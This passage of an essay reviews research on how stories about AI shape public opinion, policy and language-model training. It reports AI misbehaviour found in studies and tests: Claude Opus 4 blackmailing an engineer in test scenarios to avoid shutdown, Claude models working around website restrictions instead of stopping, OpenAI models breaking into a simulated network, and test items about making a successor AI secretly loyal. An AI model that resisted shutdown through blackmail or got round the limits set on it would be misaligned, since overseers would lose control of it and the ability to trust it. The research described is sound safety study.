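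*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory writing about either chatbots' underlying models or recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. The researchers prepared two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version stated that nobody understands how the models "think", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

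The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, so they could look for evidence of no effect as well as evidence of an effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the change in views on society is strong. The result for safety testing is less certain, because the researchers asked different questions before and after, and the later questions may have invited more doubt. The articles did not clearly change people's views about losing control of AI, even though this is the fear the report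 links most closely to films.

So a text's claims about AI probably matter more than whether it uses human verbs to describe it. That weakens one part of the report's case but supports another, since warnings did change opinions. However, Hou and colleagues tested only one reading session, and years of similar language could have an effect that an hour does not. They also tested words, while the report was mainly concerned with bodies and faces. Freire and colleagues point out that, apart from any stories, a chatbot's fluent conversation itself encourages people to see a mind behind it.

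### The distraction hypothesis

The claim that false fears crowd out present problems became much more prominent after ChatGPT's release. Critics argued that warnings about human extinction drew attention away from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. This argument, known as the distraction hypothesis, is the best-tested version of the claim, though it is narrower than the report's version, which covered any implausible fear.

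Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

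Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

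One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it. Their conclusion is reasonable for individual opinion after reading a few headlines, but the experiments are much weaker evidence about the effects of a film or years of coverage.

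A more serious limitation is that a person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but parliamentary committees have limited time and funders have limited money. Institutions could therefore neglect present harms even if the public stayed just as worried about them.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined this institutional version. They reconstructed the critics' argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

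- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies keep public discussion on future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

The critics then infer that these effects distract people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of the four. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives had power before anyone discussed extinction. On legislation, they pointed to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also argued that attention isn't always limited, since concern about extreme dangers can strengthen the case for regulating AI now. They accepted that some trade-offs exist, since removing biased and toxic material from training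 data, for instance, may do little about existential risk.

Their examples show that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received without the focus on existential risk. One of their comparisons supports the critics. They defended the emphasis on existential risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit by saying that climate summits also put global warming ahead of air pollution, but that priority, though it may be sensible, still leaves something out. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

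According to Vicsek and Pinter, Paolo Bory and colleagues hold the opposing view that stories about superintelligence and human–machine conflict could divert public attention and strategic resources from the problems of existing systems. Testing this would require records of budgets, committee time and research grants, and an estimate of what institutions would have done without the stories. Neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments nor examples of individual laws can settle the question.

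Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. If so, the Terminator could make the public too relaxed about AI as well as too frightened.

### Researchers and campaigners

Stories might also affect AI by influencing the people who build or regulate it, even if public opinion doesn't change. Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading for *What AI researchers read*. They identified six areas in which literature plays a role: what researchers study, why they chose their career, how they form communities, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics and how they picture future societies.

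This is the most direct evidence that stories reach AI laboratories, but it comes from a pilot study of twenty interviews, which can show what kinds of influence exist but not how common they are. People also remember a favourite novel more easily than the job offer or supervisor that may have mattered more. Influence isn't necessarily harmful either, since a researcher who enters the field because of Asimov may do excellent work.

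There is less evidence about policy. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter noted that scholars often claim popular culture and global policy are related but rarely examine the relationship with observational data. Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and attended their events. This is a better way to study how stories affect policy than surveying the public again, because a small group of advocates can put a subject on the international agenda whatever most people think.

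### Worry and use in 2026

Researchers have mostly studied public attitudes to AI in ways that can't establish cause. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 12.4% used survey experiments. They also found that people tend to support AI where it seems to help professionals, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it threatens their rights, as in surveillance. Trust in the institution using it matters too. A general fear of AI, whether from films or elsewhere, is therefore a poor predictor of which systems people will accept.

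By 2026 worry about AI was widespread in the United States. AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of adults held that view. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data included the Quinnipiac poll in its November comparison of five surveys.

Yet OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported in September that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. The polls cover only one country, so these figures don't show how many frightened people use AI. But they are evidence against the idea that people who fear AI simply refuse to use it. Fear may still slow the adoption of particular systems, such as medical ones, where a mistake could be fatal. It may also affect politics more than personal habits, since people can use a chatbot every day and still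 vote for stricter rules on the company that makes it.

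## How far the stories were from the technology, and what the report advised

Most of the harms the Royal Society report blames on AI stories depend on the stories being wrong. Fears can misdirect public debate only if they are false or exaggerated, and hopes can inflate a bubble only if the technology can't fulfil them. The report's case that the stories are wrong is a single sentence, which states that fictional narratives and many non-fictional ones concern either a very small part of AI research or things "decades if not centuries away from becoming a technological reality". The report cites no forecast or survey of researchers to support this claim.

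Even if the sentence was accurate, it didn't show that the fears were false. A subject may get little research because it is unimportant, or because people have neglected it. A danger can be real even if it is decades away, as the team's own example of climate change shows.

Some of the report's criticisms don't depend on the premise. The scarcity of women among the AI scientists in films is unfair, and a picture of the Terminator misrepresents software such as a spam filter, no matter when superintelligence arrives. The premise matters most for the warnings about false fears, unnecessary regulation and misdirected money.

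### A common view among experts

The team's timescale was in line with the views of other experts. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, in fields from computing to literature. Almost all thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction. One scientist dismissed the idea that AI threatened jobs or humanity, arguing that it could do only narrowly defined tasks. A social scientist expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

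The interviews are good evidence of what specialists believed, but not of what was going to happen. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were insiders and report some disagreement about how likely superintelligence was. Their article was published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released.

This view persisted after ChatGPT's release. In *Strong and weak AI narratives*, Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) classed all existing AI as "weak", meaning limited to particular domains, and wrote that "strong" AI, which would match the whole range of human intellect, had so far appeared only in science fiction. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) put large language models in the same domain-specific category as programs that play Go, and argued that an AI system can't lie because it doesn't know what is true. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell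 Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argued that stories of AI seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about us than about language models.

Rehak's category is hard to defend for language models. A chess program can't generate images, as Rehak points out, but a single language model can write software, summarise a contract and explain chemistry. The argument about lying is better, because it concerns what the word means. But a false statement can do the same damage to the person it misleads, with or without an intention behind it.

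### The premise in late 2026

Three events from the last months of 2026 show how much had changed. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse*. Three days later Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access.

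None of this, including the false step on a website, comes close to an uprising like Skynet's. But the frightening stories combine several elements, and the report gave them all the same timescale, "decades if not centuries". Human-like bodies are still mostly fictional, while great intellectual ability and software that gets round the limits people set for it no longer are. The timescale therefore now looks too long for the elements that matter most to the fear of losing control. Hermann's argument that the real risks come from governments and companies has a similar weakness, because it relied on a 2021 account of AI's abilities.

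Other parts of the report still hold. Most AI in 2026 is software without a body, so newspapers that illustrate it with metal skeletons still mislead their readers. Biased decisions and lost privacy are still real harms, even as AI systems become more powerful. The team were also right to worry about fragile digital infrastructure, but their contrast between it and robot stories no longer works. An AI that can break into a company's network is a problem of digital infrastructure that could also be the premise of a film.

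### The sentence after the quotation

One of the report's own sources, a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, had warned against dismissing these fears. The Royal Society team quoted the article to illustrate extreme hopes. The quoted passage looks forward to the end of war, disease and poverty, and stops after "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history".

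In the original article, The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the next sentence begins "Unfortunately, it might also be the last". The article opens with a warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The four scientists then discussed autonomous weapons and economic upheaval before turning to machines that people might be unable to control. They compared humanity to someone who hears that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and just leaves the lights on. They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem.

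The cut makes a warning look like optimism. The report describes extreme fears in its next paragraph but doesn't attribute any of them to these scientists, so a reader would not guess that they held both views. The warning was not obscure at CFI, since Hawking repeated both the hope and the warning at the centre's launch, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. There is no sign that the team meant to mislead anyone, but they had sorted stories into hopes and fears, and this article contained both.

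### Price against *Nature*

Huw Price, a philosopher who spoke at the project's third workshop, has given the clearest argument against setting such warnings aside. He co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he had an interest in the dispute. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to be having one, because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

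Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests a much stricter limit, using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a rough upper bound. On this view, only people who want to dismiss existential risk from AI need to be almost certain they are right.

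Price was answering a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It added that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), had made a similar complaint a month earlier, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about the technology's dangers. They wanted people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". That July, Price and the historian Matthew Connelly drafted a first reply to the editorial, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023).

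The editors' two reasons concern the effects of talking about existential risk, not whether the risk is real, so the editorial fails as a case for ignoring the danger. But Price doesn't really answer the first reason. If talk of all-powerful AI does speed up an arms race, it could make a catastrophe more likely, and by his own principle, we should then be careful about how we talk. The distraction experiments and Swoboda and colleagues' review found little support for the feared side effects, although neither ruled them out for institutions.

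Critics often object that arguments like Price's would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent an enormous disaster with a tiny probability. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That is right, but the argument then depends heavily on the experts' estimates, which are disputed. The principle also implies that a risk deserves attention without specifying how much. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks but need to understand the existential one, a compromise compatible with the principle.

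### Stories as training data

The Royal Society team expected stories to affect AI through people, such as voters, ministers and researchers. Stories can now affect language models more directly, because a model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, including science fiction, articles about killer robots and technical papers on how AI could go wrong. If most of the AIs in that text deceive people, a model playing the part of an AI assistant may do the same.

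In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four fairly small language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed, including passages about villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% computer-written documents added, including news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and film plots. The added documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

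Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option, first on questions similar to the added documents and then on questions unlike them.

| Training text | Similar questions | Other questions |
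|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to unfamiliar questions. The effect of the extra bad examples was small and limited to familiar questions. All four models then went through the same further training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The model with good examples was still the best, but surprisingly, the one with extra bad examples now did better than the one that had learned from ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

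This is a controlled experiment, which makes it stronger evidence of cause than most of the research on human audiences, but it has serious limits. The models were far behind the best ones of 2026, the researchers trained each version only once, and the models were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is not the same as acting. The filter removed safety research and newspaper stories along with novels, so the results can't show that science fiction was to blame.

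Anthropic has blamed science fiction more directly. Its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In some, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The company's technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concludes that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and didn't prepare it to use software tools. Without that preparation, the researchers think, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They wrote that it had "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

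They had some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the model's values, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas was more efficient than fiction, reducing misbehaviour across three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

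Kutasov and colleagues did not retrain a model from scratch without science fiction, so its role in the blackmail is an inference. Public versions of the claim were less careful. Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. The Euronews headline for Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, omitted even the word "believed". Since Claude Haiku 4.5, no Claude model has resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic adds that its methods can't yet rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations.

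These results unexpectedly support the Royal Society team's preference for adding stories over suppressing them. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. In many of the good examples, the AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it, so they keep the conflict that a story needs. Ed Finn, who writes about science fiction and technology, has since taken up the idea that models need better stories in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026).

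### Conveying uncertainty

The report ends with advice for "practitioners", meaning anyone who creates or uses AI stories in their everyday work or personal lives. Its first recommendation is to convey uncertainty. Practitioners should ask how confident they can be about each part of a subject, build that into the story, and find ways to interest people without adding to the hype. The report also draws on the history of nuclear power for the idea of a set of credible scenarios that the main parties agree on and the public can discuss.

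This is good advice, and the report's own timescale would have benefited from it. The report gave no level of confidence for "decades if not centuries". A range of expert forecasts, with a small chance of much faster progress, would have been more accurate in 2018 and looked much better in 2026.

People have since written detailed scenarios. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), in which AI systems take over AI research and begin to pursue their own aims. But it is one group's forecast, very different from the agreed set of scenarios the report described. Campaigners who share the group's concerns say the forecast got media attention, but that this did not automatically lead to public action.

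### New images and new voices

The second recommendation is to widen the range of images and of people. The Royal Society team suggested alternatives to the humanoid robot, such as ant and bee colonies, octopuses, and companies, which have a kind of collective intelligence. They also recommended stories about everyday uses, and more support for networks such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. A scholar whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed explained that everyday stories are rare because AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms and postal depots, where storytellers seldom go.

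The most practical response is Better Images of AI, an online picture library that the British non-profit We and AI runs with partners including CFI. The project asks artists and editors to avoid white robots, glowing brains and streams of blue code, and to show the people, materials and settings that AI involves. Dihal co-wrote a guide to it in 2023. An editor in a hurry can use the pictures for free, which addresses one of the constraints the report identified. Nobody seems to have measured whether the pictures change what readers believe. The nearest evidence is Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, in which pictures alone made no significant difference to support for AI. The null result on human-like wording is another reason to expect small effects, though a picture can still be worth replacing because it is inaccurate.

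Campaigners have tested messages more thoroughly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which in each set was most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last overall.

The researchers believe AI could cause human extinction, want stricter regulation, and were looking for the themes most likely to get people to sign petitions or contact politicians. Their method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether anyone would do either. It also doesn't test whether a message gives people an accurate picture. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots, "regardless of how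 common they may be". That may be effective campaigning, but it conflicts with the report's advice to match a story to the evidence. The result also suggests stories of extinction are less powerful than the report feared, at least for getting people to act.

### Public dialogue

The third recommendation is to hold more public dialogues, to change how people arrive at their stories about AI. The team asked funders to include money for these dialogues in large research programmes, and asked universities and others to train scientists for them. They pointed to work already under way, including a project by the innovation foundation Nesta that collected workers' own accounts of technology at work, and the Royal Society of Arts' citizens' juries on automated decisions. DeepMind, an AI company, helped pay for the juries' discussions of when people should trust AI.

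Similar events followed. In June 2023 Cheltenham Festivals and the University of Bristol brought together academics, officials, intelligence staff, business people and artists to discuss AI narratives. The resulting report concluded that the level of debate had to improve, which was roughly where the Royal Society had started. A later UK government project on AI skills shows why organisers should be careful about generalising from such meetings. Its participants thought AI tools were easy to use, while only 21% of the public said they were confident about using AI in daily life. To explain the difference, the government said the two groups had probably understood "skills" differently.

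Of the three recommendations, dialogue has the best evidence in one respect, since participants in the Society's own 2016–17 exercise asked sensible questions about who would use each system and who would benefit. But a few hundred people can't do much to change what millions read and watch. Testing whether dialogue improves decisions would require comparing policies made with and without it, but the organisers of these events have mostly published what participants said.
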